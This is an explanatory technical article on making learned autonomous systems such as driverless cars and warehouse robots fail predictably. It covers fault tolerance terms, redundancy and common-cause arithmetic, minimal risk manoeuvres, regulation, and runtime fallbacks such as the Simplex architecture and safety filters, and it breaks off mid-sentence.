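# Designing learned autonomous systems for predictable, graceful failure

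## What counts as predictable failure, and what counts as graceful failure?

A learned autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without moment-to-moment human control and whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data instead of from rules an engineer wrote. Examples include self-driving cars, warehouse robots and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Designers cannot prevent these systems from ever failing, but they can partly control how they fail, such as whether a machine halts, continues at half speed or does something nobody anticipated. Engineers have worked on this problem for decades in aircraft, railways and power stations, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work. That vocabulary fits learned systems imperfectly, partly because a trained system can fail badly even when every part is working.

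### Fault and failure

A fault is a defect or abnormal condition in a component, such as a dead sensor or a software bug. A failure occurs when the system as a whole does not do what it should. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) explains how faults lead to failures. An active fault produces an error, which the paper defines as an incorrect internal state. The error may spread from component to component, but it causes a failure only if it makes the service that users receive incorrect. Many errors never do, for instance because a new value replaces the wrong one before anything reads it. When one system is part of a larger one, its failure counts as a fault in the larger system.

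A system can also fail with no defective component. Avižienis and colleagues note that a service may fail because its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Car engineers often use a narrower definition. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines every failure as the result of a fault. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows another standard, in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, the reverse of the order above. The wider definition of failure is more useful for learned systems, because the sensors and computers may all work while the trained behaviour is wrong.

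### Stopping, limping and carrying on

Terms for what a system does after a fault are used inconsistently. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, cite 22 publications that use terms such as "fail-safe" without defining them. Some authors who define their terms call a vehicle "fail-operational" if it keeps just enough function to reach a safe stop, while others require full normal service. Outside the car industry, two authors use "fail-safe" only for a system designed not to fail at all.

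Stolte and colleagues propose assessing a system under one combination of faults, *f*, at a time. They consider the system to be in a safe state if it poses no unreasonable risk. They set *o(f)* to 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its specified function, to 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides that function, and to −1 if it is not in a safe state. They then compare the performance still available, *p*ₐ*(f)*, with the nominal performance, *p*ₙₒₘ, that engineers expect of a fault-free system.

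| Term | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ*(f)* ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ | One of two steering motors dies and the other can supply all the torque the car needs |
| Fail-degraded | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ*(f)* < *p*ₙₒₘ | An engine in "limp home" mode finishes the trip at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | *o(f)* = 0 | An automated car abandons its trip and stops where it poses no unreasonable risk |
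| Fail-unsafe | *o(f)* = −1 | The steering stops responding at speed |

These labels apply to a machine only with respect to particular faults. A car may be fail-operational if it loses one steering motor but fail-unsafe if it loses both, and one overlooked combination of faults is enough to invalidate a claim about the whole vehicle. The labels also depend on whether an engineer is describing a component or the system that contains it. A steering motor that goes limp after an internal fault is fail-safe, while the steering system is fail-operational or fail-degraded, depending on how strong the second motor is.

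An automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip should reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state that is usually a stop. Stolte and colleagues point out that this state is not necessarily safe. They draw the distinction from a 2020 technical report, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) has since replaced.

An older term, *fail-silent*, describes a component that delivers either correct output or none. Stolte and colleagues drop the term because the literature does not separate it cleanly from fail-safe, and because a sudden silence still gives information to the rest of the system. The idea remains important because many fault-tolerant designs assume that a broken part will stop producing output, which is easy to detect. A neural network, however, normally returns a well-formed output for almost any input, including inputs unlike anything in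 its training data.

*Graceful degradation* means losing performance in limited, planned steps as conditions worsen. Shelton and Koopman measure this in *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*. A system of *n* parts has 2ⁿ combinations of working and failed parts. They take the base-2 logarithm of the number of combinations that leave the system useful, and divide it by *n*. The score ranges from 0 for a brittle system, which needs every part, to 1 for a system in which any surviving part is of some use. Their example is an elevator whose drive controller normally gets its next floor from a dispatcher program. If the dispatcher fails, the elevator stops at every floor, which is slow but still gets passengers to their destinations.

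Their counting rules give the elevator in a seven-floor building a score of about 0.83, mostly because it can do without its many lights and buttons. But 12 of its 91 components, including the drive motor and emergency brake, are indispensable, so a designer who wants graceful failure has to consider the worst single loss as well as the total score. Losses can also occur when no part is broken. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (2024) defines graceful degradation in terms of environmental disturbances, which include fog, ice and low sun.

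### How a system learns what to do

The learned part of such a system is its *policy*, usually a neural network, which turns what the system observes into actions. Formally, a policy maps a state to a probability distribution over actions, as in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026). In a given state, a driving policy might assign a 90% probability to holding speed and 10% to braking.

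*Demonstrations* are recorded human behaviour, such as logs of what drivers saw and did. *Imitation learning* trains a policy to act as the demonstrators did. Its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, is a prediction task. For each recorded pair of observation *o* and action *a*, training raises the probability π(*a* | *o*) that the policy gives to the recorded action, by minimising the sum of −log π(*a* | *o*) over the data. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that researchers sometimes use other machines as demonstrators, in which case the policy need not act like a human. *Reinforcement learning* trains a policy using a numerical reward. The policy tries actions, and training makes those that lead to higher reward more likely, whether or not any person has behaved that way.

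*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the system meets in use. The world can cause it, as when a car trained in a dry climate meets snow. The policy's own small mistakes can also cause it. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a robot that grasps an object slightly askew may then face a view that no demonstration contains. A cloned policy may output an arbitrary action in such a state, according to *Learning from Observation* (2025). The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) counts this kind of shift among the main obstacles to trustworthy use.

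### Predictable to whom?

A designer may call a failure predictable because it was listed in advance. Failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering method, produces such lists, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts it to AI. For each way of failing, engineers write down the causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that would limit it. Entries range from noisy training labels to a software tool that times out. The method's usefulness depends on how complete the list is. Shelton and Koopman consider it impractical to specify every failure in advance for a system with hundreds or thousands of components, and the range of scenes that a car's camera may capture is even larger.

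People near the machine have no access to the list, so they need to be able to guess what the machine is about to do. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) defines perceived predictability as how far users feel they can tell in advance what a system will do. In its study, most of the 20 online workers asked what "understanding an AI system" meant to them mentioned predictability unprompted. One participant in a follow-up expected a system to become more predictable with experience. A pedestrian who meets a driverless car for the first time has no such experience and has to rely on what human drivers usually do. The definition also concerns a feeling, so someone can be confident about a machine's next move and still be wrong.

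Finally, the system itself may detect that it is about to fail or is already failing. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones. The detector can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm.

A designer can foresee a failure and still leave the system and the people around it unprepared. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that requires an attentive human driver, relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect degraded camera views, so its engineers had evidently foreseen the problem. In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of them killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 the regulator had identified nine incidents. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions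 in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In some of them it had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine incidents. These findings come from an open investigation, and NHTSA was still gathering evidence in July 2026, as its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows.

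### Predictable, human-like, rare and mild

A failure can be predictable without being good, and human-like without being predictable. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel fails in a human way, but with little warning and often with terrible results. A robot vacuum cleaner that stops at the edge of every dark rug fails predictably and harmlessly, but it fails constantly and in a way no person would.

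How often a system fails also needs to be considered separately from how severely it fails. Avižienis and colleagues call a system dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, and engineers generally set a maximum acceptable probability for each level of severity. These levels range from minor failures, whose harm is about equal to the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic failures, whose harm is orders of magnitude greater. A designer might reasonably accept a minor failure every week to make a catastrophic one less likely.

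Suppose a driverless car is on a two-lane road with traffic behind it when low sun dazzles its forward camera, though no part of the car is broken. The car might stop in its lane, pull over, continue slowly, or accelerate because its policy treats the washed-out image as an empty road. The scores below are based on reasoning rather than measurement, and on the assumption that the designers programmed the first three responses and never intended the fourth.

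| Outcome | Predictable? | Human-like? | Rare? | Mild? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops in its lane | To the designer; much less so to the driver behind | Not very; drivers seldom stop dead for glare | No; low sun returns on most clear days | On an empty street, yes; in fast traffic, no |
| Pulls over | Yes, to both, if the car signals and slows first | Yes, for a cautious driver | No, for the same reason | Usually, if there is a shoulder and the car can still find it |
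| Continues slowly | Yes, to both | Yes, probably the most human of the four | No, for the same reason | Only if the glare hides nothing in the car's path |
| Accelerates | To nobody | No | Perhaps, but nobody can say how rare | No |

No outcome does well on all four. Acceleration is the only one that may be rare, and it is by far the worst. Stopping in the lane is less safe than it looks, because the driver behind is looking into the same sun and may see the stationary car late. Continuing at half speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter, but the car may still hit a pedestrian its camera cannot pick out. The scores would also change with the road, and on a quiet residential street, stopping in the lane might be the best of the four outcomes.

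Strictly speaking, the terms fail-safe and fail-degraded do not apply to these outcomes, because the camera has no fault. Stolte and colleagues assume that engineers have specified the system sufficiently and fully accounted for its technological limits. They leave cases like this one to future work and to a neighbouring field, the "safety of the intended functionality". The comparison is still useful, because pulling over resembles fail-safe behaviour and continuing slowly resembles fail-degraded behaviour.

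### Two ways to shape a failure

One approach is to build in a tested *fallback*, a simpler behaviour that takes over when the normal one is no longer reliable. In the dazzled car, a *runtime monitor*, a component that watches the policy in use, would detect the glare and switch to a routine for pulling over. Engineers can test that routine thousands of times before the car reaches a road, so they can predict how it will behave. But if the monitor misses the glare, the fallback never starts, and the Tesla crashes suggest that this is a serious weakness.

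The other approach is to imitate people. Designers train the policy on human demonstrations, and may add a penalty during training for departing from human behaviour, hoping that any remaining failures will be familiar to people. A policy that has learned from drivers who slow down in glare may slow down too, without a separate detector, and other road users are used to dealing with slow, hesitant drivers. But the demonstrations may contain no glare this strong, and then the policy may do something no driver would. They may also include drivers who kept going at full speed when they could barely see, and the policy may copy them.

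A designer can combine a fallback with imitation of human drivers, but the two may lead to different actions when the car is dazzled: the fallback pulls over, while the imitator slows down and carries on, as most drivers probably would. Whether a system should fail like a person depends on how much recognising the failure protects other people, and on how many human mistakes the system also copies.

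## How do engineers make a machine stop safely or keep working after a fault?

Engineers were building fallbacks long before machines learned from data. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air if it loses a flight computer, so aviation engineers concentrated on keeping it flying. Satellite designers can rarely send anyone to make repairs, so they gave their machines ways to recover alone or to wait in a safe state for instructions. Carmakers could rely on the driver to take over until they started designing driverless cars, when they began to borrow from aviation and spaceflight.

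### Finding hazards and detecting faults

Engineers start with hazard analysis. They list the ways a machine could hurt someone, such as a car braking hard for no reason on a motorway. They then work backwards from each hazard to the faults that could cause it, or forwards from each possible fault to its consequences. Under ISO 26262, carmakers rate each hazard on three scales: how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in situations where it could happen, and how easily the driver or someone else could still prevent it. Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, and higher levels require stricter and more expensive development. Removing the driver changes the third rating, because nobody in the car can take over.

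Engineers then need a way to detect each dangerous fault. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) lists the usual techniques. A component can send a "heartbeat", a short message at regular intervals, to a watchdog timer that raises an alarm when the messages stop. This catches a program that has crashed, but it may miss one that keeps sending heartbeats while computing wrong results. A stricter monitor sends the component a challenge and checks the response. Other checks look for corrupted memory, sensor readings outside the possible range and messages that arrive at the wrong rate. The most demanding check computes the same thing in two different ways and compares the results.

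The response should fit the fault. Spacecraft engineers use a five-level scheme that *Reliability-based safeguarding of automated traffic systems* (Heinrich, Plinke and Braasch) recommends for cars. At level 0, a unit corrects its own error. At level 1, the subsystem around it switches to a spare unit. At level 2, neither remedy has fixed the fault, and it needs action across a whole subsystem or the whole platform. At level 3, the processor module or its software has failed and a second processor takes over. At level 4, the satellite has a hardware failure, or several serious failures at once, that it cannot handle alone, so it goes into a safe mode and the ground station takes control.

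### Redundancy, voting and switching

Most of these responses need spare components. A *channel* is a chain of components that can do a job from start to finish, such as from sensor to computer to steering command. With two channels, a system can compare their outputs and detect a disagreement, but as Heinrich and colleagues point out, it cannot determine which channel is wrong. Detecting the disagreement is enough for a machine that can simply shut down. For a machine that has to keep working, the standard solution in aviation is to add a third channel and a voter, which passes on whatever output at least two channels agree on. The Boeing 777's flight control system works this way. The voter has to be very reliable because all three channels depend on it.

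A cheaper arrangement has one main channel and one backup on "hot standby", already running and ready to take control. If the main channel fails, a monitor has to detect the fault, something has to stop the faulty channel from sending commands, and the backup has to take over before the machine has moved far. If designers don't make sure the faulty channel is cut off, both channels may end up steering the same car.

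Spare capacity can also come from less important functions. In an example from Heinrich and colleagues, the computer running a safety-relevant driving function fails, and the car moves that function to the computer that normally runs the entertainment system. The car shuts off the entertainment so that it can keep driving. For this to work, engineers have to rank the car's functions in advance, and the ranking may need to change with the situation.

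### What shared causes do to the arithmetic

Suppose that each of two channels can do a job alone, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million. Under that assumption, adding the second channel makes the system 10,000 times less likely to fail in a given hour.

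Now suppose that 5% of failures have a cause that disables both channels at once, such as a power surge, a flooded compartment or a bug in software that both run. If *p* is the chance that one channel fails and β is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance of losing both is roughly

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)² = 0.000005 + 0.000000009

That is about 5 in a million, and shared causes account for 99.8% of it.

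| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance per hour that both channels fail | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 times |
| 1% | About 1 in a million | About 100 times |
| 5% | About 5 in a million | About 20 times |
| All | 1 in 10,000 | None |

Adding a third channel of the same kind barely helps. The chance of three independent failures falls below 1 in a trillion, but a fault that disables two channels at once will probably disable the third, so the 5 in a million chance of a shared failure remains. Engineers gain much more by making the channels different, with separate power supplies and cable routes, different processors, and software written by different teams. ISO 26262 reflects this by letting a manufacturer meet a strict requirement with two less strictly developed parts only if the parts are sufficiently independent.

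The figure of 1 in 100 million is optimistic for two further reasons. First, it assumes that the system can always identify which channel to trust. Three channels with a voter avoid this problem, but they lose their majority as soon as any two fail, which happens about 3 times in 100 million because there are three possible pairs. Second, the figure assumes that a failed backup never goes unnoticed. If engineers test an idle backup only once every 100 hours, there is on average a 0.5% chance that it has already failed when the car needs it. The joint failure rate is then about 5 in 10 million, 50 times the original figure.

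The mistakes of two identical neural networks belong in the bottom row of the table. Given the same image, both networks compute the same wrong answer, so a voter would detect no disagreement. The second copy still protects against a failed processor. Two networks with different training data and different sensors should share fewer mistakes, but the same rare scene may be missing from both training sets. Their designers would have to measure the overlap in mistakes and could not assume that it is near 5%.

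### Cars with nobody to take over

How much redundancy a car needs depends on what its driver is expected to do. SAE J3016, a classification from the engineering society SAE, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the driver supervises constantly, so a faulty function can switch itself off. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching but has to take over on request, and the car must be able to keep steering and braking until the driver does. At Levels 4 and 5, the car must handle the fault itself because no one can be relied on to take over.

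Fu and colleagues regard three full channels, like the Boeing 777's, as too expensive for a car. Unlike an aircraft, a car can stop partway through a trip, so its backup only has to work well enough to bring it to a stop.

Software faults add a further complication, because restarting the program often clears them. Heinrich and colleagues simulated a system of two control units, each running two software units, over 12 months. On average, the system worked 99.8% of the time, and 99.7% of the time it also had a redundant component that could check another's result or bring the system to a safe condition. Yet about 14% of the simulated systems failed completely at least once during the year. The model is illustrative, so the contrast between these figures matters more than their exact values. Downtime of 0.2% adds up to about 17.5 hours a year, and an outage that is only a nuisance while the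 car is parked could be fatal in the fast lane.

### Reaching a minimal risk condition

Engineers call the drive to a minimal risk condition a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU, requires the system to diagnose its own faults and judge whether it can still do the whole driving task. If a fault does not significantly affect its performance, the system may keep driving, provided it responds safely. It must carry out the manoeuvre if it can no longer drive properly or if it reaches the limits of its operational design domain, the conditions for which it was designed. A passenger can also request a stop at any time.

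During the manoeuvre, the car warns its occupants and other road users, for instance with its hazard lights, and stops in the safest place the traffic and road allow. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, unless the failure is severe. If the failure affects the brakes or steering, the car has to allow for how well they still work. It must not drive off again until its own checks or a human operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

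At that rate of braking, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres to stop. At 130 km/h it needs 9 seconds and 163 metres, and it has to stay in its lane and avoid other vehicles the whole time. Finding a good place to stop takes longer. Fu and colleagues mention another design team's estimate that it could take several minutes. So a car that is fail-safe as a whole needs some parts that keep working after the fault.

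### A design with mathematical proofs

Fu and colleagues at the chipmaker NXP and Eindhoven University of Technology designed such a car around three unequal channels. The nominal channel does the everyday driving. The safety channel has fewer sensors, simpler algorithms, and its own controller and network, and can manoeuvre the car to a stop. The emergency channel uses no sensors and only brakes.

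Monitors work at three levels. The first checks the sensors and the driving software, and the second checks the main computers. The third runs on the separate safety controller and checks the networks, the power supply, the brakes and the steering. The second and third also check each other. Only the third has to be developed to the strictest requirements, which keeps the cost down. When a monitor finds a fault, the car switches from its normal mode to one of four degraded modes.

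| Mode | What triggers it | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | A fault in the safety channel | The nominal channel drives to the nearest repair shop |
| Comfort Stop | A fault in the nominal channel's sensors or driving software, or conditions outside the design domain | The safety channel pulls over gently |
| Safe Stop | A fault in the main control computer's monitor or in the primary network | The safety controller cuts that computer's power, then pulls over quickly or stops in the lane |
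| Emergency Stop | A further fault during a Detour, or a failure of the safety controller during a Comfort Stop | The emergency channel brakes without seeing |

In one example, three faults occur in a row. A sensor fails, and the first-level monitor detects the fault but breaks down before it can report it. The second-level monitor detects that the first is no longer working properly and shuts down the driving software, and the car begins a Comfort Stop. Before the car comes to rest, the safety controller stops responding to the second-level monitor's challenge, so that monitor brakes the car.

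Because nobody could test every such sequence on a road, the team used formal verification. They described each component as a set of possible states and the events that move it from one to another, and had a program check every combination that the whole system could reach. The final model had more than a billion states and ten billion transitions, and the check took several days on a powerful server. It proved five properties:

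1. The system never deadlocks, meaning that it never reaches a state in which nothing further can happen.
2. Exactly one component controls the vehicle at any time, and that component is not faulty.
3. From normal driving, the system always moves to Detour, Comfort Stop or Safe Stop when necessary.
4. From Detour, it always moves to Emergency Stop when necessary.
5. From Comfort Stop, it always moves to Safe Stop or Emergency Stop when necessary.

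The method found a mistake in an earlier version. The design passed every check when the model network could hold one or two waiting messages, but with room for three, the checking program ran for more than ten days and then found a deadlock. Fault reports from the safety controller had filled the network, so the command to start a Detour could not get through. Road tests would probably not have revealed this.

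However, the proofs apply to a model whose conditions are easier than those on a real road. The model assumes that monitors detect every fault, that switching between modes is instantaneous, and that the power supply and the safety channel's network never fail. It also allows only combinations of faults that leave some degraded mode available. The proofs therefore show that the car will enter a degraded mode if one is available, but not that one always will be. The model excludes a power surge that disables both channels, which is the kind of shared cause that dominates the arithmetic above. It also leaves out the danger of the stop itself, since it treats a car as safe from the moment it enters Safe Stop or Emergency Stop, even if it is braking blindly on a motorway.

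### Handing control to a person elsewhere

A backup can also be a person in a control centre. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) proposes shifting responsibility for decisions and control from the vehicle to a remote safety operator in steps. At the lowest level of intervention, the vehicle drives itself. At intermediate levels it shares the task with the operator, and at the highest level the operator takes full responsibility. The paper turns these levels into four modes for a self-driving parcel van: full autonomous driving, limited autonomous driving, manual driving (which may be remote) and an emergency stop. Either the vehicle or the operator can trigger some changes of mode, but only the operator can trigger others.

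In one example, a broken-down car partly blocks a motorway lane. The operator sees it on the live sensor feed, slows the automated vehicle until it has passed the car, and then restores full autonomy.

The van's onboard monitor checks two conditions. The first is that there are no obstacles in an area around the van, which the monitor recalculates from the van's speed and steering. If the number of laser-scanner points inside the area exceeds a threshold, the monitor treats them as an obstacle. The second is that the camera image is sharp enough, which it may not be at night or with a leaf on the lens. If either condition fails, the control software switches the van to a safer mode. The team wrote this software as a state machine in a tool that generates program code matching it one to one, which makes the switching logic easier to verify. They tried the method in a laboratory and on a test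 track.

The method requires the vehicle to have a fast mobile network with little delay. It treats every violation as critical and leaves minor failures for later research. The operator is also not a fully independent backup, because a leaf that blinds the van's camera blocks the operator's view too, unless other sensors or roadside cameras can fill in.

The law may limit what a remote operator can do for a driverless vehicle. A 2021 German law requires a technical supervisor who can stop the vehicle or authorise particular manoeuvres. Under the European Commission's rule, a remote operator may request a stop or confirm a manoeuvre while the vehicle is stationary, but may not drive it.

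### What the standards and rules require in late 2026

SAE J3016, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not laws in themselves, and each covers a different part of the problem. J3016 defines who is responsible for the fallback at each level of driving automation, but does not specify how good the fallback must be. ISO 26262 covers hardware and software faults. Under it, engineers specify the safe state a car should reach after a fault, if one exists, and how soon it must get there. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system is not capable enough for the situation. One way to comply is to monitor whether the car is still within its design domain and bring in a fallback when it is not. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. The argument must cover faults and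 degraded operation, but the standard does not prescribe a particular fallback.

The EU regulation's sequence of self-diagnosis, manoeuvre and standstill is binding and in force. Until this year, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a fully automated type in the EU annually. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting that limit, starting with automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. A self-parking car must go directly to its minimal risk condition if it detects damage or misuse. A brief positioning error that only makes the car appear to have left its permitted area is not a reason to do so.

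UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping has been in force since January 2021. An amendment described in *UN R157* (2022), from UNECE, the UN commission whose vehicle forum writes these rules, raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on the minimal risk manoeuvre. In June 2026 the forum approved two broader texts for automated driving systems in general. They will take longer to come into effect than the month or so expected in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, countries have six months to object to the first text, draft Regulation No. 185, so it cannot enter into force before late January 2027. The second, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, depends on action by each country. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains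 that signatories are expected to start incorporating such a regulation into national law, but may report back that they cannot.

According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new UN texts on automated driving rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on audits of the manufacturer, a safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use. They distinguish systems that may call on a human from those that may not. In the first kind, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition" if the person does not respond, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by Autocrypt, a vehicle-security company. SAE argues in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the accompanying guidance, that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe and legal place after leaving the design domain, whether or not there is such a person.

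Reporting requirements are less strict. Manufacturers must report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. SAE's *ADS* (2026) interprets this to mean that they need not report a vehicle that stopped somewhere unsafe. If regulators accept that interpretation, they may learn little about how safely these manoeuvres end.

### When there is no fault to detect

Almost everything described so far starts when a monitor detects a faulty part, but a neural network can fail while every part works. The EU rule allows for this with a separate category for hazards "without system faults", and it lists low sun glaring into a camera as an example of a critical scenario. It also requires the car to recognise light levels, fog and rain as possible limits of its design domain. The design by Fu and colleagues can respond to such conditions with a Comfort Stop, even though no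 part has failed.

This works for conditions that engineers can name and measure, although their measurements may not be good enough. Aniculaesei and colleagues cite a crash analysis by Abdel-Aty and Ding, who found that automated vehicles had about five times the accident rate of human drivers at dawn and dusk, but did better than human drivers in rain. Changing light probably made obstacles harder to recognise.

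Other mistakes happen without any measurable change in conditions. For example, on a clear day, well within the car's design domain, its network might classify a cyclist with an unusual trailer as background. The processor works correctly, the heartbeats arrive on time, the outputs are within range and a second copy of the network gives the same result. A channel with different sensors and algorithms might detect the cyclist, and the disagreement would be a warning, though the car would still need a way to choose between the channels. If that channel misses the cyclist too, nothing triggers the fallback, however thoroughly engineers have tested it.

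## How can a tested fallback be built around a learned policy?

Engineers can often work out which situations a simple fallback can still rescue, even though they can't list every mistake a neural network might make. A monitor can therefore check whether the fallback would still work after the policy's next action, without judging whether the policy is right. This check can keep a robot from driving into a wall even when every part of the robot is working. It can't help with obstacles that go undetected, such as a cyclist with an unusual trailer. It also doesn't catch mistakes that ruin a task without putting anyone in danger, so some designers add a second monitor to detect signs that the policy is about to fail.

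### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version of the first idea is the *Simplex architecture*. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test complex new controllers and update control software on safety-critical machines without putting the machines at risk. It has three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a learned policy, runs the machine in normal operation without any proof that it is safe. A simple controller, which engineers have verified, typically stops the machine or does something similarly modest. A decision module switches to the simple controller when the high-performance controller proposes an action that could lead to danger. In the version in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module also switches back once the machine is safe and stable.

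The module has to switch while the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) separates *admissible* states, in which the machine breaks no safety limit, from *recoverable* states, from which the simple controller can keep it within those limits from then on. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate the difference with a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything yet, but it is not recoverable because braking can no longer prevent the crash.

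Consider a warehouse robot heading for a shelf at speed *v*. If it can brake at rate *b*, it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. The module can't wait until the shelf is exactly that close, because the policy might speed up before the next check. If checks are τ seconds apart and the robot can accelerate at no more than *a*, the module has to switch when the shelf is closer than

*v*τ + ½*a*τ² + (*v* + *a*τ)²/(2*b*)

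The first two terms are the distance the robot could cover before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. A slow monitor therefore keeps the robot much further from shelves than braking alone requires. At 2 metres per second, with braking of 2 and acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 1 metre to stop. The module has to switch 1.31 metres from a shelf with ten checks a second, and 2.69 metres away with two.

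The safety proof covers the simple controller and the switch, so it does not depend on what is inside the policy. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller. The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system, which responds to an imminent crash whatever the pilot's condition, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

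Like the proofs for Fu and colleagues' car, the guarantee holds only for a model, so worn brakes or a wet floor could void it for the warehouse robot. The switching rule must also be redesigned for each system. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the car's software computes every position the car might soon reach and switches to the fallback if any of them overlaps an obstacle or a position that another vehicle might reach. These sets of positions grow as the software predicts further ahead, so in dense traffic the car may switch to avoid collisions that would never have happened.

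*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) traces the difficulty to how well engineers know which states are recoverable. If they underestimate the recoverable region, the machine abandons its task too soon, and if they overestimate it, the machine switches to the fallback too late. Some designs reduce early switching by combining several fallback controllers, which together can recover from more states than one can.

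### Filtering single actions

A *safety filter* interferes less. It lets safe actions through and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe action. If the policy commands 2 metres per second but the robot can stop in time only from 1.2 or less, the filter commands 1.2 and the robot continues its task more slowly. Filters can "chatter", switching on and off rapidly, which is one reason *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* favours Simplex for machines with limited computing power.

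A filter can also take a machine into situations its policy was never trained on. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, studied this with policies trained to imitate drivers. They call an action safe if it leaves the car some way to avoid a collision, whatever other drivers do. Their software looks for an emergency stop or an evasive manoeuvre that would work. It divides the possible accelerations into a grid of boxes, checks each box, and moves any action in an unsafe box to the nearest safe box. The car also stores the last fallback that passed the check and carries it out if no box passes.

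Designers can add such a filter during training or after it. Geiger and Straehle give an example of how adding it afterwards can go wrong. A human driver always keeps the same distance from the car in front. A policy trained to imitate this driver occasionally gets too close because of a small learning error, but it learns during training to recover. When designers then add the filter, the only action it allows at that point is a move onto the side strip. The policy has never been there and has not learned how to leave, so the car stays on the side strip.

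They compare the two options mathematically over a drive of *T* time steps. Let ε measure how far the trained policy's mix of situations and actions is from the human's, and *c* be the maximum cost of a single step. If the filter is present during training, the policy's total cost differs from the human's by at most 2ε*Tc*. If designers add the filter afterwards, the difference can grow in proportion to ε*T*² in the worst environments. Doubling the length of the drive therefore doubles the limit in the first case but may quadruple the difference in the second.

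In Geiger and Straehle's experiment, however, training with the filter was only slightly better than adding it afterwards. They used about 1,500 car trajectories that drones had recorded above a highway. Imitators without a filter crashed or left the road in 11 to 22% of test runs. None did with a filter, even if it was added after training. For the more flexible type of policy, the average error relative to the human driver's actual path was 0.57 or 0.58 after training with the filter and 0.59 when the filter was added afterwards. The best imitator with no filter had an error of 0.44, so the filter made the policies safer but less like the human drivers they had learned from.

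The zero also has limited meaning. The other cars replayed their recorded movements and could not react. The simulation also removed any car that fell behind the imitator, so it could not test whether the imitator's emergency braking would have caused a rear-end collision.

### Ordered fallbacks

Sometimes no available action passes the safety check. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, give the robot an ordered list of fallbacks for this case. In normal operation, a learned policy and other planners propose up to 16 short sequences of actions, and a learned model ranks them by predicted progress and risk. A *shield* with no learned parts then rejects any sequence that breaks a rule. The rules cover collisions, joint limits, steep slopes and forbidden areas. They also require that the robot could still brake to a stop afterwards. However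 highly the learned model ranks a sequence, it cannot overrule the shield. If the shield rejects everything, the robot tries four responses in order:

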